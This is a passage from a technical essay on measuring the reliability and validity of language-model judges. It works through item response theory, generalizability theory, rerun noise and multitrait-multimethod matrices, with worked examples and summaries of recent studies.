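The researchers altered each prompt in three small ways, by putting typos into five prominent words, adding three line breaks, or replacing five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges from four model families then scored summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and images at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word.

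Two indices summarise each fitted model. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_j)+\overline{\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here q̂ is the estimated quality of response j and σ² is its uncertainty. The researchers accept values of ρ above 0.7. To calculate the *consistency index*, C_V, they group the responses by the score they received, compute the variance of estimated quality within each group, and average over the groups. They repeat this for each of the four versions of the prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean, accepting values below 0.10. They attribute a high C_V with an acceptable ρ to sensitivity to the prompt, and a low ρ to the judge.

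The results for SummEval, the set of news summaries, show how uneven judges are. Each cell gives C_V and then ρ.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05, 0.92 | 0.04, 0.93 | 0.25, 0.91 |
| Factual consistency | 0.05, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.07, 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.06, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.89 | 0.21, 0.89 |
| Coherence | 0.29, 0.94 | 0.06, 0.92 | 0.09, 0.89 |

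No judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on all but coherence, while GPT-4o-mini passed on coherence but failed badly on factual consistency. The paper recommends detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning to make judges more consistent, but its results are mixed. Adding both cut GPT-4o's C_V for dialogue naturalness from 0.28 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.11 to 0.47.

C_V is also a poor guide to what kind of change occurred. If a new prompt lowers every score by one point, the groups contain the same responses, so C_V is 0 despite the change in strictness. Yet a very small change can fail the cut-off. Suppose a judge uses only scores of 2 to 5 and scores identically under all four versions, except that one response gets a 1 under one version. That response forms a new group with no variance, so the published formula divides by a larger number of groups, and C_V rises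 from 0 to more than 0.11. For one judge under several prompts, the fitted thresholds and discriminations are more informative because they show strictness and scale directly.

### One shared quality

The graded response model has only one q for each response. If one version of the prompt made the judge score politeness instead of accuracy, the model would therefore treat that version as a weak measure of accuracy, as the one-quality straight-line model would, and give it a low discrimination. If two of the four versions scored politeness, q would become a mixture of accuracy and politeness. If all four did, the model could fit perfectly with q representing politeness.

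A change of construct can therefore appear only as *misfit*, a pattern of scores that the fitted model does not predict. In the headphones example, polite answers would score higher than predicted under one version and curt answers would score lower, and the same pattern would appear on a rerun. None of the paper's four metrics measures the fit of this model.

A high ρ does not rule out such a problem. The model treats scores from the four versions as independent evidence about q. But a judge may make the same mistake under four nearly identical prompts, and the model would then treat that one mistake as four separate pieces of evidence. The image judges had ρ between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlations between their scores and human ratings were close to zero. Apparently, these judges precisely measured something other than what the human raters had in mind.

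### When strictness depends on the case

Researchers in the tradition of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch use a simpler model and pay more attention to misfit. They keep the model fixed and treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the construct. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this approach to language models that rate hate speech. For comment n, question i and rater j, their model gives the log-odds of choosing answer k over the next lower answer:

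$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = q_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

Here q is how hateful the comment is, d is how hard it is to agree with the question, s is the rater's severity, and t is the threshold between the two answers. The model has no discrimination term, so a change of scale must also appear as misfit.

The data came from a corpus of 50,070 comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions ranging from sentiment to whether the comment calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed q and d at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models on the same scale.

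*Differential rater functioning* occurs when a rater's severity depends on the condition, such as the order of the questions or the group a comment targets. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, severity rose for most models. The rise was statistically significant for the four with the lowest scores on a general capability index. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. The latter would reduce an even chance to 35%.

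This analysis gave each model one severity per question order, so it could detect a change in strictness but not a change of construct. Detecting a change of construct requires letting severity vary with the content too. For the original order, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to label a comment hate speech, and they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. A similar analysis by target group found 82 significant adjustments out of 126. For example, every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims.

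Repeating these analyses under each question order would show whether the reversal only made the models stricter or also changed what they responded to. A team could apply the same approach to the headphones answers by estimating severity separately for polite and curt answers of known accuracy. If the model scores curt answers lower than equally accurate polite ones under a new framing, that framing rewards politeness. To run this test, the team must first suspect that politeness affects the scores and label the answers for it.

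### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, starts from the design of the study. Suppose a judge scores every response under every phrasing of an instruction, several times each. The score of response j under phrasing f on run m is

$$X_{jfm} = \mu + R_j + F_f + (RF)_{jf} + e_{jfm}$$

Each term after the overall average μ has a variance. The response variance, σ²_R, shows how much the responses differ when averaged over phrasings. The phrasing variance, σ²_F, captures differences in strictness. The interaction, σ²_RF, shows how far the effect of a phrasing varies from one response to another, and σ²_e is rerun noise. Here is a small invented study with two runs per phrasing:

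| Answer | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
| One small slip | 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| "60 days", very friendly | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

An analysis of variance gives mean squares of 16 for responses, 3 for phrasings, 1 for the interaction and 0.17 for reruns. Each of the first three also contains variation from other sources, which has to be subtracted. Dividing by the number of scores behind each average then gives the variances:

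$$\sigma^2_e = 0.17 \qquad \sigma^2_{RF} = \frac{1-0.17}{2} = 0.42 \qquad \sigma^2_F = \frac{3-1}{6} = 0.33 \qquad \sigma^2_R = \frac{16-1}{4} = 3.75$$

The responses account for 80% of the total, phrasing for 7%, the interaction for 9% and reruns for 4%. A real study would need far more than three responses and two phrasings, but the arithmetic would be the same.

The *dependability coefficient*, Φ, is the share of variance that comes from the responses when a team averages over a given number of phrasings, n_F, and runs per phrasing, n_m:

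$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_R}{\sigma^2_R + \dfrac{\sigma^2_F+\sigma^2_{RF}}{n_F} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_F\,n_m}}$$

One run of one phrasing gives a Φ of 0.80. Ten runs of that phrasing raise Φ only to 0.83, while one run of each of ten phrasings raises it to 0.98 with the same number of calls. The calculation can also start from a required reliability and find the cheapest design that reaches it, as in an exercise in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025).

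A score can change because of noise, strictness, scale or construct. Noise and strictness each have their own variance here, but changes in scale and construct both contribute to the interaction variance. In the example, the gap between the best and worst answers shrinks from 5 points to 3 and the middle answer stays halfway between them, so only the scale changes. Now suppose the middle answer gets 6 and 6 under each phrasing, while the worst gets 4 and 5 under the first and 3 and 4 under the second. All four variances stay the same, but stretching or shifting the scale can no longer turn one phrasing's averages into the other's. Generalizability theory shows how large the interaction is, and an item response model can then test how much of it a change of scale explains.

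### Why rerun noise comes first

With only one run per phrasing, a team can't separate the interaction from rerun noise and would attribute both to the phrasing. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces rerun noise but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that pairwise verdicts flipped on 14% of reruns on average, and that temperature 0 prevented only 43% to 79% of the flips. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark, so no single noise allowance would suit every judge.

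Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe a project that failed because of this noise. They planned to study how a judge's assessment of a solution changes as it reads more of the reasoning, and they preregistered the tests their judge had to pass. In one test, the judge ranked ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and the researchers repeated 100 requests unchanged the next day. They required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78% did.

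In a follow-up, typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the judge had not drifted overnight. Agreement at four commercial providers ranged from 74% to 88%. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to give the same output regardless of how many requests it handles at once. Rankings disagreed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy. Server load can therefore produce noise of this size, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is the cause at commercial providers.

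How noisy the rankings look also depends on the statistic. The full rankings matched only 78% of the time, but they had the same solution in first place 95% of the time and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. A rewording that changed a fifth of the full rankings would therefore show no effect beyond noise, but changing a fifth of the pairs would be a large effect.

The prompt's effect is even harder to separate from response quality when the responses are closely matched. In another of their tests, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. In about 84% of the problems, the solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The two closest estimates typically differed by about 0.0000000003, while a rerun typically moved an estimate by 0.007. The probabilities themselves were stable, but the typical rank correlation between runs was only 0.40, against a required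 0.90. Averaging would not have made the test pass. In simulations of a related scoring method, even a design with 748,000 calls failed all 500 attempts.

A noise estimate is useful only if it uses the same judge, responses and statistic as the comparison between framings. Alternating the framings during data collection is also sensible, so that a busy hour at the provider does not affect only one of them.

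### Coefficients that describe the responses

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests whether a reliability coefficient computed from a single run could replace these reruns and rephrasings. The coefficient is KR-20, the version of Cronbach's α for yes-or-no scores. The study used 210 short answers to science questions, constructed so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

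KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. KR-20 is low because the ten checklist points are only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.098. The formula for α gives 0.52 for ten points with that correlation. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

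The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. Its errors instead clustered in certain questions and answers. Clustered errors can raise a reliability coefficient, and here they pushed KR-20 back up.

The paper criticises, on similar grounds, the 0.7 cut-off for ρ in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a lower value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Like Φ, ρ rises when the responses differ more in quality. If the response variance in the worked example were 1 instead of 3.75, Φ for a single run would fall from 0.80 to 0.52 without any change in the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability* also reports results that count against its own cut-off. GPT-4o's ρ for the naturalness of dialogue was 0.57 on a 3-point scale,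 below the cut-off, but 0.95 on a 5-point scale. Comparing ρ between judges on the same responses and scale is still reasonable, but the absolute level does not show whether a model can judge.

Claims about the judge itself require either correct labels or varied phrasings. On labeled science answers, Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained, so it was too lenient. Varied phrasings help even when a judge gives the same score on every rerun. Reruns would give such a judge a perfect coefficient of 1, but Φ averaged 0.865 in simulated studies with three phrasings. Three phrasings are still too few for a precise estimate, since Φ ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of those studies.

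### Intervals that leave out the prompt

The same variances determine how far a team can trust an average score. For N responses, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2_R}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_F}{n_F} + \frac{\sigma^2_{RF}}{N\,n_F} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{N\,n_F\,n_m}$$

An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the terms that shrink as N grows, so it omits the phrasing term, σ²_F/n_F, which stays the same however many responses the team adds. With the variances from the worked example and one phrasing, the usual 95% interval is ±0.41 points for 100 responses and ±0.13 for 1,000. If phrasing effects are normally distributed, those intervals contain the average over all phrasings only about 49% and 18% of the time.

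*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated evaluations in which the prompt, the judge and the temperature all affected scores. Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew. Using three prompts and allowing for their variance kept coverage at around 55%, and adding three judges brought it to about 85%. This undercoverage matters if a result should hold for any reasonable prompt. A team that only wants the average under its own fixed prompt and judge can use the ordinary interval.

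Messing also measured these sources of variance in a safety benchmark, using 141 items, five phrasings, three judges, three temperatures and eight reruns. The interaction between items and judges accounted for 43.9% of the variance, because the judges disagreed about which items were safe. Phrasing accounted for less than 5%, which is probably an underestimate because a language model wrote the phrasings as close paraphrases. Even so, a second judge would have improved precision more than a better prompt in this benchmark.

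Shares of variance do not carry over from one task or format to another. Differences in the judges' overall level explained 1.7% of the variance when judges rated the ideology of texts from 1 to 5, and 20.7% when they chose between two texts, although the two set-ups differed in more than the answer format. The shares also depend on the scale of analysis. For the safety verdicts, about 94% of which were "safe", the share due to the interaction between items and judges rose from 44% to 87% on a log-odds scale.

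### A new judge or a new framing

If the judge model has changed along with the prompt, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the framing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes a related problem, "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", in which scores for the same responses change and accuracy alone cannot show whether the new judge is more capable or has different biases. Upgrading from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons from 46% to 62%, while no step from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference on any dataset.

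Replacing the judge can change model rankings far more than rerunning the same judge. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top of the leaderboard on all ten reruns. But it ordered 18% to 29% of model pairs differently from the Claude Sonnet judges, although answers cut off by a length limit may have affected these figures.

A judge can also change without the team noticing, because a provider may redirect an undated model name to a newer model. Zhu and Zhang recommend recording the model name returned with every response. This helps detect a replacement but cannot prove that nothing changed. In their next-day test, all the recorded model information stayed the same, but 22 of the 100 rankings changed.

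To separate the two effects, a team can score the same responses with every combination of judge and prompt. The averages below are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| New judge | 6.4 | 5.2 |

A team that changed the prompt and the judge at once would see only a drop from 7.2 to 5.2. In the full table, the new prompt lowers the average by 0.3 points with the old judge and by 1.2 with the new one, so the size of the framing effect depends on the judge. The team should rerun each cell and compare individual responses as well as averages. It has to collect the data while the old judge is still available. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison between two versions of Gemini Pro because the provider withdrew the older one during the study.

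## Comparing several qualities under several framings

A correlation between two framings of one question is hard to interpret on its own. If accuracy scores from two framings correlate at 0.55, both sets may reflect accuracy, or both may reflect fluent writing. Scoring a second quality, such as clarity, under the same two framings helps separate these explanations. If the accuracy scores do measure accuracy, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with the clarity scores from either framing.

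Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They proposed measuring several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For example, psychologists could measure assertiveness and friendliness through both a questionnaire and ratings by acquaintances. For a prompted reward model, the qualities are the traits and the framings are the methods.

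### Four kinds of correlation

| Quality | Framing | Campbell and Fiske's term | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | monotrait-monomethod, or reliability | scores repeat on a rerun |
| same | different | monotrait-heteromethod, or validity | the framings agree about the quality |
| different | same | heterotrait-monomethod | the qualities go together, or the framing colours both |
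| different | different | heterotrait-heteromethod | the qualities go together |

*Convergent validity* requires the correlations in the second row to be clearly above zero and large enough to be useful. *Discriminant validity* has three conditions. First, each second-row correlation should exceed the correlations between different qualities under different framings. Second, it should exceed the correlations between different qualities under the same framing. Third, the qualities should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. For example, if accuracy correlates more strongly with completeness than with friendliness under one framing, it should do so under the others.

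### A matrix that fails

In this invented example, an answer's score is a rating from 1 to 10 under the first framing and the number of yes-or-no checks it passes, out of ten, under the second. Each diagonal entry is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt.

| | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | Clarity, 1 to 10 | Accuracy, checks | Clarity, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 to 10 | 0.90 | | | |
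| Clarity, 1 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| Accuracy, checks | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 | |
| Clarity, checks | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The correlation between accuracy scores under the two framings is 0.55, which is well above zero, so the framings converge. It also exceeds the 0.35 correlation between accuracy under one framing and clarity under the other. But it is lower than the 0.70 correlation between accuracy and clarity under the same framing, so the matrix fails the second discriminant condition. An answer's clarity score under the first framing predicts its accuracy score under that framing better than its accuracy score under the second framing does.

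A simple additive model shows where the variation comes from. Rescale every score to a variance of 1 and write the score for quality j under framing f as

$$x_{jf} = q_j + u_f + e_{jf}$$

Here q and e are quality and error, as before, and u is the framing's effect on that response, whichever quality the judge is scoring. This effect differs from one response to the next, as it would if the 1-to-10 prompt favoured long answers. Let V stand for each part's share of the variance and φ for the correlation between the two qualities. If the framing effects are unrelated to each other and to the qualities, then

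$$V_q = 0.55 \qquad \varphi V_q = 0.35 \qquad \varphi V_q + V_u = 0.70 \qquad V_q + V_u = 0.90$$

The quality therefore accounts for 0.55 of the variance. The second equation gives φ = 0.35/0.55 = 0.64, and the third gives a framing share of 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Error makes up the remaining 0.10. The fourth equation is a check, and it holds because 0.55 and 0.35 add up to the reliability of 0.90. If the reliability had been 0.95, the extra 0.05 would be repeatable variation specific to one quality under one framing.

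Here is the same analysis next to a matrix that passes:

| | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same quality, different framing | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Different qualities, same framing | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both different | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Share from the quality | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Share from the framing | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Share from error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between the qualities | 0.64 | 0.38 |

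Both judges are equally repeatable, so reruns alone would not distinguish them.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to assess ergonomic tests, sums up the condition that fails here as a requirement that trait factors be stronger than method factors. That isn't quite right, since the quality share in the failing matrix (0.55) is larger than the framing share (0.35). Under the model, the condition is

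$$V_q(1-\varphi) > V_u$$

The left side counts only the variation that the two qualities do not share, which is 0.20 here. A judge can therefore fail because accurate answers in the sample also tend to be clear, or because its general impression of an answer affects both scores. In the first case, adding clear but wrong answers to the sample would lower φ.

A change in strictness or a uniform change of scale does not affect correlations, so the matrix can reveal only noise and changes of construct.

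### Factor models and framings that are too alike

Campbell and Fiske compared the correlations by eye. Later researchers fitted factor models, which estimate how much each quality and each framing contributes to the scores. The most natural version gives every quality and every framing its own factor and lets the framing factors correlate, as they would if two prompts both favoured long answers.

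This *correlated-methods* model often fails to produce a usable solution. Herbert Marsh and Michael Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried it on several hundred real and simulated matrices. Most of the time, the software either found no solution or returned an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance.

The failing matrix shows why. Let ψ be the correlation between the two framing effects, which the calculation above set to zero. The equations become

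$$V_q+V_u=0.90 \qquad V_q+\psi V_u=0.55 \qquad \varphi V_q+V_u=0.70 \qquad \varphi V_q+\psi V_u=0.35$$

Four equations with four unknowns look solvable, but the fourth follows from the others, since 0.55 + 0.70 − 0.90 = 0.35. Many solutions therefore fit perfectly, including these three:

| Correlation between framing effects (ψ) | Quality share | Framing share | Correlation between qualities (φ) |
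|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |

David Kenny and Deborah Kashy (1992), in *Analysis of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix by Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, showed that the model has no unique solution whenever the loadings are equal, however many qualities and framings there are. Real loadings differ a little, so the model can have a unique solution, but that solution is very sensitive to sampling error.

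The table also shows that framings that are too alike can agree because they share a bias, which accounts for most of the 0.55 agreement between the accuracy scores in the last row. If ψ were 1, the framings would have the same effect on every response, and the supposed validity correlation would only be another estimate of reliability. A matrix built from five close paraphrases can therefore look excellent while revealing little about accuracy.

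A second version, the *correlated-uniquenesses* model, has no framing factors. It lets the parts of the scores that the qualities do not explain correlate within each framing. Marsh and Bailey found that it almost always produced a proper solution. But the model assumes that different framings have unrelated effects, so if the last row of the table were true, it would still give a quality share of 0.55 instead of 0.20.

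*A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) makes one method the reference and gives it no method factor. "Accuracy" then means whatever the reference framing measures repeatably, and each other framing gets a factor for what the reference can't predict. In the failing matrix, the repeatable parts of the two accuracy scores correlate at 0.55/0.90 = 0.61, so the reference explains 37% (0.61²) of the repeatable variation under the other framing. This model suits a team that has already validated one prompt and wants to replace it. If nobody has validated the reference, the model only shows how far other prompts depart from it.

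### Two rubrics that barely agree

Dividing 0.55 by 0.90 is an example of the *correction for unreliability*, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. It estimates what the correlation between two measures would be without random error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

The numerator is the observed correlation, and the denominator contains the two reliabilities.

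The correction matters in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026), which studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and offers the user hints of one to three words. One rubric rated each hint on nine principles, such as being pertinent and unobtrusive. Another, from an earlier system called LlamaPIE, rated how much the user went on to use the hint. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.127 over 199 hints, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.26. For hints from two other models, the correlations were 0.185 and 0.264.

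When a single judge scored the same items twice, its scores agreed at 0.672, but Talukder and Haque do not state which rubric it used. If both rubrics had that reliability, the corrected correlation would be 0.127/0.672 = 0.19. If one had that reliability and the other were perfectly repeatable, it would be 0.127/√0.672 = 0.15. With one rubric at 0.672, the other's reliability would have to be below 0.10 for the corrected correlation to reach 0.5. The missing detail therefore makes little difference, and noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

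The rubrics differ in much more than wording, though. The judge using the nine principles received only the last 700 characters before the hint, while the judge using LlamaPIE's rubric received the whole conversation, including what followed the hint. LlamaPIE's top two scores require the user to have acted on the hint, so a pertinent hint that goes unused can't receive either one.

Human ratings suggest that the two rubrics measure different things. People rated one model's hints higher on the LlamaPIE scale when the model could use stored facts about the user (4.01 against 3.18), although most of the ratings came from one person. The hints written without those facts scored higher on the nine-principle rubric, on which Talukder and Haque base no claims, by 3.29 to 3.09 with one judge model and 3.70 to 3.16 with another.

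### Matrices from published data

Researchers first applied the matrix to language models using personality tests. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) treated two questionnaires as the methods. It accepted discriminant validity for a trait if the trait's correlation with the matching scale exceeded its correlations with the other scales by more than 0.40 on average. This average can hide one pair of traits that the test fails to distinguish.

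*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked the conditions one comparison at a time. Models played 75 fictional characters and public figures. Each persona rated itself on six personality traits, chose what to do in multiple-choice scenarios, and wrote open-ended answers that an LLM judge scored.

The correlation for the same trait across methods was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. It exceeded the correlations between different traits under different methods in 79% of tests, and those between different traits under the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three in every test, but creative imagination met the two discriminant conditions (the comparisons with different traits) in only 33% and 18% of its tests, respectively.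 This failure is not apparent from the average correlation for the same trait across methods, which was high at 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues also computed a concordance coefficient, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread. Between the self-ratings and the free answers, the correlation averaged 0.71 and the concordance 0.59, so the scores differed in level, spread, or both.

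*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the matrix to LLM judges. A panel of judges decided, under each of five protocols, whether an interview transcript contained enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms of depression. Verdicts on the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol.

These favorable averages cover only 270 of the matrix's 990 correlations. The other 720 link different symptoms under different protocols, and without their average, readers can't calculate how much of the variance the protocols account for. Under the additive model, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26, even if the protocols' effects were unrelated. Xu and colleagues also call the five protocols five judges, so the protocols may not be framings in the sense of one judge given several instructions.

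The pooled figures also depend on which transcripts the team includes. The two averages were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese transcripts, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English ones. The two sets also differed in source and type of interview, so this comparison can't show whether language caused the difference.

A later panel of three judge models also did well on this comparison, with averages of 0.514 and 0.235. Xu and colleagues then edited transcripts to change the evidence, for example by having a speaker retract an earlier statement, or added distractions that should not have changed the verdict. In each of the six groups of tests, no judge reached the intended verdict in more than 33% of cases, while human annotators did so in 80% to 92%. Faulty prompts and technical errors explain some of the early failures, but accuracy stayed low after the researchers fixed them.

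Judges can evidently agree on something specific to each symptom without applying the definition of evidence. For example, they might respond to whether the transcript mentions sleep at all. The matrix would then pass even though all the methods had converged on the same wrong construct.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, held the prompts fixed and used seven models as the methods. The models scored 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the share of specific words. For that last measure, the models had to count names, dates and similar details and divide by the length of the text. For a looser version, they gave a general rating of how specific managers' answers were. The explicit counting rule did not improve agreement between models, and if anything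 reduced it. The answers in each call averaged about 3,900 words, so the models may have counted badly, which would explain why the more precise definition didn't help.

### How much of an AI preference belongs to the instrument

Researchers who study the welfare of AI systems ask models what they prefer, and published results conflict. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) deliberately varied the instrument. In August 2026, Hung put the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models through five instruments, five times each. The first instrument had the model choose between two outcomes. The second and third offered points with a rising penalty and recorded when the model stopped taking the points. One stated the penalty in numbers and the other in words. The fourth had the model give an exchange rate between outcomes, and the fifth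 had it predict its own choice.

Hung used generalizability theory to separate two ways in which models differed. Some differences in how they ranked the outcomes held across instruments, with a variance of 0.0279. Others appeared only under particular instruments, with a variance of 0.1963. The headline figure is the second as a share of both:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279} = 87.6\%$$

This share covers only the two components, which together make up about 21% of the variation in scores, while noise between repeats accounts for 31%. Some apparent dependence would arise by chance. In 200 simulated studies where every instrument reflected the same preferences, the share averaged 27.8% and stayed below 36.5% in 95% of them. The measured share is far above that range, and it remained between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not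 suit the verbal scale.

Agreement between similar methods can be misleading. Averaged over models, the rankings from the choice task and from self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points games at 0.86. But the choice task correlated at 0.01 with the numerical points game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. A researcher who had compared only choices with predicted choices would have reported nearly perfect convergent validity. Hung notes that an error in the verbal game's wording could explain the negative value.

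The main analysis covers only five models because three others, including Claude, had missing answers. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measures how well differences between models carry over to other instruments. It was 0.894 for human oversight and 0 for four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights.

Hung estimates that a dependable profile of a model's preferences (a coefficient of 0.80) would require averaging about 38 instruments. The average would be stable, but that would not show that a price, a threshold and a choice reflect the same preference. The models were also answering questions about themselves, and the instruments differed far more than two wordings of a rubric do. The 87.6% is therefore a reason to be cautious about untested instruments, but it can't be used as an estimate for judges.

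### Proposals for capability tests and rubrics

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a geometric version of the matrix for evaluating language models. They represent each output as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translation, are the methods. The traits are how much the outputs move, where they are centred, and how much ground they cover. For example, the paraphrase instability score is the average distance of V outputs from their centre:

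$$\text{PIS} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert o_v - \bar o \rVert$$

A second score divides the average distance between the centres for different languages by this number. Sakhawat and colleagues take a value near 1 as proof that translation causes no more instability than paraphrasing. But centres vary less than single outputs. If language had no effect, the ratio would be about 0.5 with nine paraphrases per language and equal random scatter, so a value of 1 may indicate a real shift.

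The larger problem is that the scheme measures different traits by different methods. For instance, it uses paraphrasing and translation to measure instability, and prompts on contested topics to measure coverage. Campbell and Fiske's discriminant conditions require several traits measured by the same method, so the scheme can't be used to test them. Sakhawat and colleagues also exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning.

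Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that larger models do better on most benchmarks, so a factor model may extract "capabilities" that mainly reflect size. Kearns instead lets size predict the capabilities, which in turn predict the scores with some error. This model fits a large set of leaderboard results better than an ordinary factor model. Judges' scores can have the same problem. If the responses come from both weak and strong models, accuracy and clarity will rise together, and the two will look harder to separate than they are among responses of similar standard.

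Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply only the discriminant half of the method to the text of a rubric. A panel of simulated experts rates how relevant each criterion is to the task's objectives, and also rates decoys, including general statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field. Good criteria should score clearly higher than the decoys. This check can expose a vague rubric before anyone uses it, but even with a rubric that passes, a judge could still give every criterion the same score.

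### What a full matrix for a judge would need

A test of one judge could have it score three qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and friendliness, under three framings. The framings should differ as much as possible while still being meant to measure the same quality. One could ask for a number, another could ask a series of yes-or-no questions, and the third could ask the judge to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) has a similar design, in which LLMs score separate essay traits under two prompt conditions, one giving only the traits' names and the other giving full descriptions.

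With 500 responses, two runs and a separate call for each quality, the test takes 9,000 calls. It yields nine reliabilities and 36 other correlations: nine for the same quality under different framings, nine for different qualities under the same framing, and 18 where both differ. A correlation of 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish it from 0.70. The researchers should publish every correlation, because averages can hide a quality that fails.

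The responses should preferably come from models of similar strength and, as in the invariance test, be chosen so that friendliness and accuracy aren't linked as they usually are. Balancing the sample this way changes how the qualities correlate, so the team would also need an ordinary sample to learn how the judge behaves in normal use.

Knowing the true values would make the results much easier to interpret. For the headphones question, the researchers can write responses whose accuracy they control and use the true values as a further method, which shares none of the judge's biases. If the quality in the additive model is accuracy, the judge's scores should correlate with the true values at the square root of the quality share. The three solutions that fitted the failing matrix equally well therefore imply different correlations: 0.74 for a quality share of 0.55, 0.63 for 0.40, and 0.45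 for 0.20.

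## Whether the judge scores separate qualities or one general impression

When a judge gives an answer high marks for accuracy, clarity and friendliness, the answer may have all three qualities, or the three scores may reflect a single favourable impression. Psychologists use the term *halo* when a general impression influences scores that are meant to be separate. Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920.

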